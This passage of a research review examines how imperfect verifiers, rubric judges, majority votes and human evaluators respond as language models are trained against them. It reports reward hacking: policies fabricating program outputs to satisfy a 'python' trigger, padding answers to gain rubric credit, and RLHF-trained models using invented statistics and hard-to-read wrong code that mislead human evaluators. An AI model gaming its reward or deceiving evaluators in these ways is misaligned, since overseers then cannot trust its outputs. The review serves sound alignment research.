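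A model's score can also rise when the theory predicts no gain, as it does for random rewards, which have a $J$ of zero. Gupta and Joshi report that one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 points from correct ones. Models from other families gained little or got worse. Some researchers attribute the gain to a side effect of the training algorithm that strengthens the model's existing tendencies, while others cite evidence that the model had already seen many of the test problems. Under either explanation, an improved benchmark score is weak evidence that a policy learned from its rewards.

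### Errors that a policy can learn to produce

Egashira and colleagues chose a task where they could control a verifier's errors exactly. Two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, had to solve sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Each training step used four answers to each of 64 new sums, for 500 steps. A program always knew the right answer, so the researchers could add errors to the verifier and still measure the policy's true accuracy. Afterwards they tested each policy on 500 new sums:

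| Verifier's errors | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Approves a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Approves answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Approves any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Approves any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

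Label noise can lead to delay, plateau or collapse. Random errors mostly caused delay, meaning that accuracy rose more slowly but ended near the result without errors. However, OLMo3-7B finished 13.5 points lower when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers, so a delay can reduce final accuracy considerably when training has a fixed length.

Systematic false negatives also delayed learning, because the policy could learn to avoid them. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer in English. The false negative rate began near 100%, then fell quickly as Qwen switched to Chinese. OLMo instead padded its answers with repeated English words, which made the language detector misidentify them. A policy can avoid such errors only if they depend on something it can change. When a verifier rejects every answer in some subject area, the policy gets no useful signal there.

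The plateaus came from false positives that the policy could easily produce. When the verifier accepted answers close to the right one, it soon approved nearly every output. GRPO and its variants learn from reward differences within a group, so the policy stops learning when every output in a group gets the same reward. The policy trained on "Certainly" mostly kept its correct reasoning and put the word at the start.

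With "python", the policy switched to writing a short program, then making up a number and presenting it as the program's output. The verifier approved this every time.

$J$ alone can't explain the collapse. This verifier never rejected a correct answer, so its FNR was zero and $J$ equalled $1-\text{FPR}$, which can't be negative. In the tilted model, accuracy can't fall when $J$ isn't negative. But a real update also changes the probability of similar outputs, an effect the tilted model leaves out. Rewarding a few wrong answers that contained code made the policy more likely to write code everywhere, including on sums it would otherwise have solved. GRPO also tends to favour whichever approved approach is already common. In Rad and colleagues' equations for several correct approaches, the most common one eventually displaces the others, and a common wrong approach that the verifier always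 approves could do the same.

To explain why one word caused a plateau and another a collapse, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$, the feature that makes the verifier approve an output:

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^*(y)$$

$S_t$ is the set of outputs that contain the trigger, and $A^*(y)$ is the score that an output would get, relative to its group, from a perfect verifier. $C(t)$ is positive if outputs with the trigger tend to be better than the rest. They measured this for three-word phrases in OLMo's answers before training, then trained about 60 policies, each with a different phrase as the trigger. Four of them show the pattern:

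| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

"Reason step by" came from the instructions in the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat them without answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was less than half as common, and the policy stopped using it before it could do harm. The starting policy also matters because it determines how common a phrase is at first. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen never wrote "python", so the verifier that ruined the other policies had no effect on it.

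The initial false positive rate was a poor predictor of the damage. In one comparison, the researchers took the verifier that accepted answers close to the right one and removed half of the interval, so that it accepted only errors above the right answer or only errors below it. This verifier approved fewer wrong answers at the start, but the policies trained on it did worse, especially OLMo. The full interval accepts near misses on both sides of the right answer, whereas with half of it, a policy can get more approval by shifting its answers toward the accepted side.

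Making a trigger unreliable helped more. When "python" won approval only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the trigger. In the worked example from the third section, the model ended up producing convincingly wrong outputs because the supervisor approved them more often than correct ones. Here the verifier always approved correct answers, so an unreliable trigger was approved less often than a correct answer.

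The main results held across three repeated runs and on a model with 32 billion parameters. The errors were artificial, but Gupta and Joshi describe similar collapses with language models as judges, where the policy found a kind of output that the judge approved regardless of content. In one such experiment, 5 of 10 otherwise identical runs collapsed, so whether a policy finds the weakness depends partly on chance.

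### Test suites that let wrong programs through

Software tests are a common source of natural false positives. If the tests miss a bug, they approve the same faulty program every time, so the error is systematic. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how this affects training, and fixed the main hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the results.

The experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small model, on 250 short Python problems from a standard collection that has about three tests per problem. One group of policies trained on those tests, and another trained on a separate set of about 105 tests per problem. The groups were otherwise identical, with five runs of 400 steps each.

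The policies trained on the weak tests earned 8.4 points more reward during training. On held-out problems, which Zhang always scored with the larger set of tests, they scored only 0.2 points lower. The statistical analysis put the gap at no more than about 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set in advance. The share of approved programs that failed the stronger tests barely changed, from 14.5% early in training to 15.2% at the end. In two other model families, runs of 800 steps showed no increase in this share either, although in one of them a modest increase could have gone undetected.

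These errors gave the policy no general trick to learn, because a wrong program has to pass the tests for its own problem and nothing like "Certainly" works for every problem. On the problem that produced the most false positives, the 55 wrong programs that Zhang confirmed were all different. Models without this training already made most of the same mistakes. Correct and wrong programs that pass get the same reward, so training doesn't favour either.

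The FPR can rise even when the share of wrong programs among the approved ones stays constant. In the tilted model, if a verifier always gives the same verdict on the same output, all approved outputs become more common in the same proportion, so the share of them that are wrong doesn't change. But the FPR rises as the rejected outputs disappear. Zhang's result is therefore compatible with a rising FPR that did no measurable harm.

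The stronger tests also overstated the number of wrong programs that were approved. An audit of all 2,821 approved programs that had failed those tests found that only 48% were definitely wrong. Most of the others failed because of faults in the tests or ambiguities in the problems. Zhang doesn't extend the conclusion to larger models or longer runs, where a policy might learn a trick that these policies missed.

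### Correcting the reward

If the error rates are known, the classical correction carries over to reinforcement learning. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive a backward correction that makes the reward right on average. With $r$ equal to 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, it has the form

$$\hat r=\frac{r-\text{FPR}}{J}$$

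For the invented supervisor, an approval becomes 1.14 and a rejection becomes −0.29, so the average is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones.

GRPO's normalisation would undo this correction if the correction were applied first, because it removes any change that subtracts the same constant from every score in a group and divides them all by another. Gupta and Joshi note that both Cai and colleagues and El Mansouri and colleagues therefore apply the correction after normalisation. Egashira and colleagues describe the effect of Cai's correction as essentially a change in the learning rate. That makes sense for random errors, which shrink the useful signal without changing its direction.

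Cai and colleagues also propose a forward correction, which needs only the false negative rate (FNR). Developers can estimate this rate during training by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a second verifier. In tests with real verifiers, Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points over an uncorrected rule checker. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of existing reward models from labelled data, and their correction improved accuracy by up to 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 points on code.

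Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested the forward correction on a different kind of error. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a dataset whose reference answers were wrong answers the same model had generated. Earlier work had found that this did surprisingly little harm. Zhu and Kang rechecked the supposedly wrong answers, found that 16.4% were right, and removed those before training.

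When all the references were wrong, accuracy on MATH-500 was 9.0 points lower than when they were all correct. When half were wrong, the forward correction brought no consistent improvement, even with the true error rates, and neither did four other modified algorithms. All five remained 3.1 to 7.3 points behind ordinary GRPO trained on clean data.

A correction based on average error rates can fail because the rates differ sharply between questions. Suppose that a policy gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and other wrong answers 30% of the time. If the reference is that particular wrong answer, the verifier rejects every correct output (a false negative rate of 100%) and approves 40 of every 70 wrong ones (a false positive rate of 57%). $J$, which is 1 minus both rates, is then −0.57. On a question with the right reference,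 $J$ is 1. The correction treats both questions alike, so it can't reverse the push towards the wrong answer on the first one. Reversing it would require identifying the wrong references.

As the policy gives the stored wrong answer more often, the false positive rate on that question rises, even though the reference never changes. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop. The policy earned 149% more reward when the references were its own old mistakes than when they were correct, because it was already likely to repeat those mistakes.

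*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* argues that a label affects training only if the current policy can produce an output that matches it. Yet Zhu and Kang found that using random numbers as reference answers did more harm than using the model's own mistakes, and left accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the starting model's. The argument implies that random numbers should be nearly harmless, because the policy would seldom write them. One possible explanation for the harm is that GRPO amplifies rare matches. If one answer in a group of 16 matches by chance, its normalised score is 3.9, so a few such matches could have a large effect.

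"Destructive" is too strong a word for the result with the model's own mistakes, because the policy trained entirely on wrong reference answers still did better than the starting model on single attempts. It did about as well as a policy rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. But when given several attempts at each problem, it scored up to 6.1 points lower than the starting model did with the same number of attempts, so it had lost some of its ability to find other solutions.

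Zhu and Kang also studied mistakes by human annotators. They checked 600 examples from a standard dataset for translating questions into database queries and found errors in 372 of them. Training five large models on the corrected examples instead of the originals raised their accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points. The forward correction again failed to close the gap.

### Preference errors that depend on the features of the outputs

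Preference labels can also have systematic errors, and these can defeat methods for detecting wrong labels. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) trained simulated robots to walk or run. A program compared pairs of movements using the true reward, and the researchers reversed 10% to 40% of its preferences. In some runs they chose the pairs at random, and in others they chose pairs that looked alike or that the current reward model scored nearly equally.

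RIME, the method used to train the robots, removes or reverses labels that contradict the reward model's predictions. This works for random errors, since many of them fall on pairs where the reward model is confident. If the errors fall on pairs with nearly equal scores, neither label contradicts the prediction much, so RIME can't identify which is wrong. The affected pairs also change as the reward model learns.

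With 40% of the preferences reversed, the average true reward on the running task was 309 when the errors were random and 2 when they were on the pairs that the reward model was least able to tell apart. But on one of the walking tasks, errors on such pairs were no worse than random errors at 40% and less harmful at 30%. When the errors were systematic, methods that did not try to detect errors beat RIME in 94% of the running comparisons and in 56% and 63% of those on the two walking tasks.

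Systematic errors can also do less harm than random ones. Li and colleagues used a small vision-language model to judge which of two images showed a simulated cart balancing a pole better. The model was wrong about 46% of the pairs, but a policy trained on its labels still learned to balance the pole fairly well, while a policy trained with the same rate of random errors failed completely. Most of the model's mistakes were on pairs of nearly identical images, where choosing the wrong one made little difference. On a harder task, in which a robot arm had to push a ball into a goal, the model's mistakes also tended to fall on similar images, but no policy learned the task.

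## How accurate are automatic evaluators on a model's outputs as it trains?

Few researchers have measured an automatic evaluator's errors repeatedly while a policy trains against it. In the studies that exist, weak judges gave more undeserved credit as training went on, while a stronger judge showed no such trend. Most of these studies use other language models as the reference, so they directly observe growing disagreement between evaluators, some of which may not be due to errors by the weaker one.

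### Measuring error rates at each checkpoint

To track a supervisor's accuracy, a researcher samples new outputs from each checkpoint, a saved copy of the policy from some point in training. The supervisor labels these outputs as it does in training, and the researcher compares its labels with more reliable labels for the same outputs to calculate the false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR). The researcher should report the two rates separately, since the overall error rate also changes with the share of correct outputs.

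Suppose that a checkpoint yields 200 wrong outputs and the supervisor approves 20 of them. The estimated FPR, with a 95% confidence interval, is

$$10\%\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.1\times0.9}{200}}\approx10\%\pm4\text{ points}$$

With 200 wrong outputs at each of two checkpoints, an apparent rise from 10% to 15% could easily be due to chance, because the difference has a margin of error of about 6.5 points. A researcher needs about 700 wrong outputs per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size.

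Wrong outputs also become harder to find as the policy improves. In the worked example, half of the starting policy's outputs are wrong, so 400 outputs contain about 200 wrong ones. At $\lambda=4$ only 6.5% are wrong, so finding 200 requires reliably labeling about 3,100 outputs.

These margins assume that the outputs are independent, but several answers to one question usually aren't. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight answers to the same question. At that correlation, 200 wrong outputs from 25 questions carry about as much information as 42 independent ones, and the margin grows from 4 points to 9. One output from each of 200 questions would be a much better sample.

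A test set collected before training takes less labeling, because it needs reliable labels only once. But the mistakes in it are the starting policy's. In the worked example it would give an FPR of 12% at every checkpoint, although the FPR on the policy's current outputs is already 48% at $\lambda=4$. Accuracy on a fixed set still partly predicts whether training with a judge will improve the policy. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi describe, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse than it was at the start, and judges with 92% or more improved it. There are many exceptions, such as a process reward model that resisted deliberate attacks before training but was still exploited during it.

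Gupta and Joshi propose, as a reporting standard, that researchers measure the false positive and false negative rates, or $J$ with a margin of error, on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. They also propose that researchers report a trusted reward alongside the training reward, give results for the best checkpoint as well as the last, and repeat runs. Measuring the evaluator only at the start and end can reveal a lasting change but would miss an evaluator that got worse and then recovered, which does happen.

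### When the reference is wrong too

Reliable labels are easy to get for arithmetic but expensive for medical advice, so researchers often use a stronger judge as the reference. The judge's mistakes can look like drift in the supervisor. This can happen, for example, when the supervisor approves every correct output and 10% of wrong ones throughout training, but the judge rejects 5% of correct outputs along with every wrong one.

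If 500 of 1,000 outputs are correct, the reference marks 525 as wrong, including 25 that are correct. The supervisor approves those 25 and 50 of the others, so its measured FPR is 75/525, or 14%. When 900 outputs are correct, the reference marks 145 as wrong, including 45 that are correct, and the supervisor approves 55 of those 145. The measured FPR rises to 38%, even though neither judge has changed or become worse at judging the new outputs.

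Errors that the two judges share have the opposite effect, because comparing the judges doesn't reveal them. If the reference judge in the worked example also approved every convincingly wrong output, it would find almost no mistakes at $\lambda=40$, when more than half of the outputs are wrong. Adding judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine leading models were so correlated that the panel was worth about two independent votes. In another experiment they describe, a policy trained against one judge produced outputs that also fooled the stronger judge meant as a check.

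Having people check some of the reference labels at every checkpoint would help, but people may also have trouble judging a policy's later outputs.

### Rubric rewards under a weak and a strong judge

Rubric rewards can train a model on questions without a single right answer. Each prompt comes with a list of weighted criteria, such as whether the answer gives the usual age range for a childhood injury. A judge model decides which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria it marks as met, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

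*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts. In each domain, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, the model answered 300 test prompts, and a panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judged the answers by the same criteria as the training judge.

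The main measure is the exploitation rate. For prompt $i$ and criterion $k$ with weight $w_{ik}$, let $N_{ik}$ be 1 if the training judge credits the criterion at this checkpoint but did not at the previous one. Let $U_{ik}$ be 1 if all three panel members reject it. Then

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum_{i,k}w_{ik}\,N_{ik}\,U_{ik}}{\sum_{i,k}w_{ik}\,N_{ik}}$$

| Training judge | Domain | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
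|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak judge's 65% rate is a share of the credits that were new since the last checkpoint, not of all criteria. It also differs from an FPR, which divides by the number of unmet criteria. Before training, the same judge disagreed with the panel's majority on only 17% of medical criteria, giving undeserved credit on 10.3% of all criteria and withholding deserved credit on 6.8%.

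The exploitation rate can also rise without any increase in mistakes. If 100 of 256 new credits are undeserved, the rate is 39%. If the policy then makes fewer real improvements and earns only 54 deserved new credits by the next checkpoint, along with another 100 undeserved ones, the rate rises to 65%.

The reward curves are better evidence that the weak judge's error rates changed. If $p$ is the share of criteria that the answers really meet, the judge's average score is

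$$p\,(1-\text{FNR})+(1-p)\,\text{FPR}=\text{FPR}+pJ$$

If the error rates are constant and $J$ is positive, this score can rise only if $p$ rises. Under the weak judge, the training reward rose until around the end of the run, but the panel's score peaked partway through and then declined. So at least one of the judge's error rates, measured against the panel, must have changed. Under the strong judge, the two scores stayed close together.

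Results on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, agree with this. A different model graded the answers. The policy trained with the weak judge scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept its gains to the end. In policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate under the weak medical judge also rose by about 25 points. But each configuration had only one run.

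It is less clear how many of the strong judge's apparent mistakes were real. The researchers compared all the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 labels per domain, using a score that averages performance on met and unmet criteria. The panel members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100, the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 75 to 76. The strong judge was as good as the panel on this test, so some of the 15–28% may be the panel's mistakes. The experts labelled answers by older GPT-4 models, not by the trained policies, so the comparison can't show whether the panel stayed accurate on later outputs.

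The kinds of mistake hardly changed during training. The researchers used language models to sort 53,447 cases of undeserved credit into three groups of similar size: the answer met only part of a criterion, the judge inferred something the answer never stated, or the judge accepted a related point in place of the required one. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. An audit before training could therefore have identified these weaknesses but badly underestimated how often they would cause mistakes.

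Panel checks are expensive, so the researchers also tried a measure that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write ten answers, and compared how probable those answers were with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta=\text{average of }\frac{1}{|y|}\Big(\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi(y\mid x,\text{rubric})\Big)$$

where $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens. $\Delta$ approaches zero as the policy learns to answer without the rubric as it would with it. Within each run it had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score, and it peaked within 100 steps of that score. It can tell a developer when to stop training, but it gives no error rate and doesn't identify which criteria the judge gets wrong.

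Even a judge that applied the medical rubrics perfectly would have rewarded longer, less accurate answers. When the same three panel models compared answers using the rubric, they preferred the policy trained with the strong judge to the original model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less factually correct, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and under 9% went to checking facts or penalising unwanted content.

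### The gap between a cheap judge and an expensive one

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had two models grade the policy's answers to prompts outside the training set, once every 20 training steps. GPT-4o-mini was both the training judge and the proxy, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, was the "gold" judge.

When Qwen3-8B was trained on medical prompts, the gold and proxy scores first rose together. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 points to as much as 44. On science questions, the gold score had fallen about 22 points from its peak by step 600.

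Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge can't produce this pattern, because it would only shift one curve up or down. However, constant error rates don't produce a constant gap between a judge's score and the true score. If a judge always has an FPR of 50% and an FNR of zero, and the share of met criteria rises from 20% to 40%, its score rises from 60% to 70% and the gap shrinks from 40 points to 30. Still, by the equation above, constant rates can't make the proxy score rise while the true score falls.

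Yang and colleagues acknowledge the remaining possibility that the gold judge's errors changed. But the answers they examined from late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late science answer reached the length limit. A real decline in quality is therefore more likely.

They propose leaving out a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so that the policy can't rely on any one of them. With about half of the criteria left out, the average gold score over steps 400 to 600 was 2 points higher on the medical benchmark and 7 points higher on the science one. They also report how both judges graded each criterion at step 600, from which the error rates follow:

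| At step 600 | Medical, full rubric | Medical, half left out | Science, full rubric | Science, half left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria met, by the gold judge | 48.7% | 52.3% | 46.0% | 53.4% |
| Undeserved credits, share of all criteria | 41.5% | 37.9% | 43.4% | 34.7% |
| FPR relative to the gold judge | 81% | 79% | 80% | 74% |
| FNR relative to the gold judge | 5% | 6% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

In the medical runs, the method cut undeserved credits by 3.6 points but barely changed the false positive rate. Undeserved credits fell mainly because the answers met more criteria, which left fewer to credit wrongly. The judge still credited about four in five of the criteria that the answers did not meet.

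Before any training, the same GPT-4o-mini gave undeserved credit on 10.3% of medical criteria in the other rubric study. The two studies used different policies, prompts and reference judges, so the contrast with 41.5% is only suggestive. Yang and colleagues also ran nearly all of their configurations only once.

Researchers can tell more precisely when such a divergence starts if they add the judge's bias themselves. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, and the divergence began between step 68 and step 478, depending on the bias and the task.

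### Majority votes against known answers

Majority-vote rewards are easier to assess, because researchers can train on mathematics problems with known answers and withhold those answers from the policy. He et al. tracked reward accuracy, the share of outputs that get the same reward from the majority vote as from the true answer. The fall in reward accuracy described in the third section therefore doesn't depend on a second judge.

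If the majority answer to a question is right, every output gets the right reward. If it is wrong, the procedure misjudges the outputs that match it (a share $m$) and those that are correct (a share $c$). With $q$ as the share of questions on which the majority is right, and $m$ and $c$ averaged over the other questions,

$$\text{reward accuracy}=q+(1-q)(1-m-c)$$

In the run that started with 37% of majority answers correct and 92% of rewards correct, $m+c$ was therefore only about 13% on the questions with a wrong majority. If the policy became unanimous without changing any majority answer, $m$ would rise to 100% and reward accuracy would fall to 37%.

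How far reward accuracy falls in practice depends on the model. He and colleagues trained several models on about 17,000 problems. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, reward accuracy dropped to nearly zero by step 200, so the majority answer was wrong on almost every question. Accuracy stayed above 80% throughout for a model of the same size that had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40. Even with the most stable settings they found, training on the full set collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

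Performance stayed stable for 600 steps with training sets of 32 or 128 problems, but collapsed with sets of 512 or more. In an extreme test, the researchers chose 32 problems on which the policy's majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers was right, but the policy had improved on two separate benchmarks. So, at least when there are few training questions, a supervisor's accuracy on them is an imperfect guide to what the policy learns.

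An evaluator's accuracy can also recover after it drops. In a further experiment, two models learned to combine given numbers into a target number, and each judged its own solutions. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200, which He and colleagues attribute to the policy exploiting its own judgements, then recovered and stayed above 50%. The true reward kept rising. The policy was also the judge, so its judging may have improved along with its solutions.

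### Checkers that never change

He et al. expect external checks to hold up better because a compiler or proof checker doesn't become less reliable as the model improves. But a checker's average accuracy can still fall if the policy finds outputs that pass without doing the intended task.

Gupta and Joshi describe logic puzzles in which the policy had to infer a general rule from examples, but the checker tested only whether the rule gave the right label for each example. From about step 250, the training reward and the true reward diverged as the policy learned to list the labels instead of finding a rule. In Zhang's experiment, by contrast, no general trick could pass the incomplete software tests, and the share of approved programs that were wrong barely changed. For checkers that compare outputs with a reference answer, the survey still treats declining accuracy during training as a hypothesis.

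The evidence is more direct for process reward models. An offline one is fixed before reinforcement learning begins, while an online one keeps learning from the policy's new outputs. Gupta and Joshi say that an offline one loses accuracy as training proceeds, citing the 2025 work on PRIME, a training method that uses an online process reward model. They don't say how much accuracy is lost.

In a separate experiment in the survey, researchers trained a policy against a process reward model and then rephrased the policy's solutions. The rephrasing removed 43% of the gain in reward. If it left the reasoning intact, that part of the gain came from style. This test needs no reference answers, but it can't catch a mistake that is convincing in any wording.

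### Are a better model's mistakes harder to detect?

Among judges that work without a reference answer, Gupta and Joshi cite one verifier whose true negative rate, the share of wrong answers it rejects, falls from 0.68 to 0.17 as the generator gets stronger. These rates are equivalent to the FPRs of 32% and 83% in the third section. Zhou and colleagues measured them on solutions by two different models, not by one model during training.

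These two generators differ in ability, but they also come from different companies. The stronger one, Qwen3-32B, belongs to the same family as the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, which might accept familiar reasoning more readily. That can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern held for nearly all 15 judges and also for questions about general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. But a comparison between models is only indirect evidence of what happens as one policy improves, whereas the rubric and majority-vote experiments tracked changes within a training run.

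Stronger judges were of limited help on difficult problems. On hard mathematics problems, judges' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on correct and on wrong solutions) levelled off at around 65% as their own problem-solving ability increased. Balanced accuracy equals $(1+J)/2$, so 65% corresponds to a $J$ of only 0.3. Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to filter out wrong solutions, and GPT-4o's advantage shrank as the generators improved. With the strongest generators, filtering by either judge raised the share of correct solutions by at most 10 percentage points.

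## Do human evaluators make more mistakes as the model is trained?

In some experiments, people judge a model's outputs less accurately after training than before, but whether accuracy falls or rises depends on what the training rewards. Few studies have measured this against known answers, and critics have found serious faults in how the best-known study trained its model.

### People's judgements before and after RLHF

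In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In the reading task, QuALITY, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, APPS, the model wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

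The reference answers to the reading questions came from three to five people working without a time limit. A program counted as correct if it passed every APPS test for its problem, 34 on average.

Wen and colleagues used three training rewards. For reading, one reward model imitated human judgements of arguments on this task, and another learned general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.49 for the full set of tests and 0.63 between evaluators.

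| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| FPR | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Change in approval, points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| of which wrong outputs | +11 | +8 | +14 |
| of which correct outputs | −5 | +1 | 0 |

The last two rows follow from the others if the share of correct outputs stayed the same, which it nearly did. The error rate rises when evaluators approve more wrong outputs and falls when they approve more correct ones. On programming, approvals and errors rose by almost the same amount, so nearly all the extra approvals were of wrong programs.

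Evaluators also became more confident in their mistakes. After training, they more often reported 100% confidence in wrong answers to reading questions and 75% confidence in wrong programs. The payment scheme discouraged them from choosing 50%, so these figures aren't true probabilities.

Evaluators didn't know which model had produced an output and never saw the same question twice. The FPR covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise. Evaluators put at least as much effort into judging the trained model's outputs. They used the full three minutes on reading questions in both cases, and spent 558 seconds per program, compared with 540 before training. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up.

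The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The matched sample had about 100 questions that both models got wrong, so if one person judged each output, the 18-point rise in the programming false positive rate has a margin of error of about 13 points.

Wen and colleagues also read the outputs and the evaluators' explanations. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, they were more consistent and backed by invented statistics or selective quotations. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, which made them harder to read, so evaluators relied on three to five tests of their own. These programs could pass all of the tests, whereas the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first one.

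### Stories that the model could not read

In the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) disputed this experiment, which they had originally set out to build on. They found that the training code cut the reading passages to 482 tokens, about a tenth of their average length. When they checked the shortened passages with GPT-4o, it classified 86% to 88% of them as lacking enough information to answer the questions.

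The reward models didn't see the passages. They scored each argument given only the question and the two possible answers, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but had almost no information about whether it was right. Such a supervisor has a $J$ (defined in the third section) close to zero, and the tilted model predicts no gain in accuracy however long training lasts. The policy could still learn to argue better. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the policy ended up choosing the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions.

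They then gave the full passage to both the policy and the general reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the policy write its justification before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

This is strong evidence that the original set-up prevented the policy from learning the reading task, but it doesn't show which change fixed the problem. In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and format but went back to the shortened passages and the reward model without the story. They define reward hacking as accuracy falling while the reward rises. In this run, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing information, yet here it disappeared with the information still missing. Their definition is also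 narrower than the effect that Wen and colleagues reported, because people can become easier to mislead while accuracy stays flat.

Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how well people would judge the corrected policy's arguments. For the programming task, they found that the code cut off 30% to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The limit may have pushed the policy towards dense code, which would explain some of the loss of readability. They did not retrain the policy on this task with corrections, but said they would be somewhat surprised if truncation explained most of the effect.

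The original team stood by its claim in a published reply, arguing that truncation is common in popular training software and that companies without a leading laboratory's computing power may face the same problem. It said it had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because people with limited time can't check a long document either. That last point is partly fair, since a reader gets through perhaps 700 words in three minutes and the passages ran to nearly 4,000. But the evaluators, unlike the reward model, could at least look up a quotation. An appendix to the original paper lists the reward models' inputs without the passage, but the paper's main text presents the set-up as standard RLHF and doesn't mention that the policy saw only a fragment.

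The dispute is about how the policies were trained, not about the human measurements. Evaluators who were paid for accuracy and didn't know the source of the outputs accepted more wrong ones after training. This shows that a policy can become harder for people to judge when its reward depends on looking right and it has little chance of learning to be right. It is much weaker evidence of how often this happens in a well-built RLHF pipeline, or how large the effect would be. Wen and colleagues also ran a control experiment that rewarded true correctness instead. Accuracy improved and the false positive rate rose far less, which is consistent with this interpretation.

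### Training for correctness can also make outputs harder to judge

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics and rewarded only the right final answer, so the reward did not depend on persuading anyone. The model's solutions still became longer, with each problem solved in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right.

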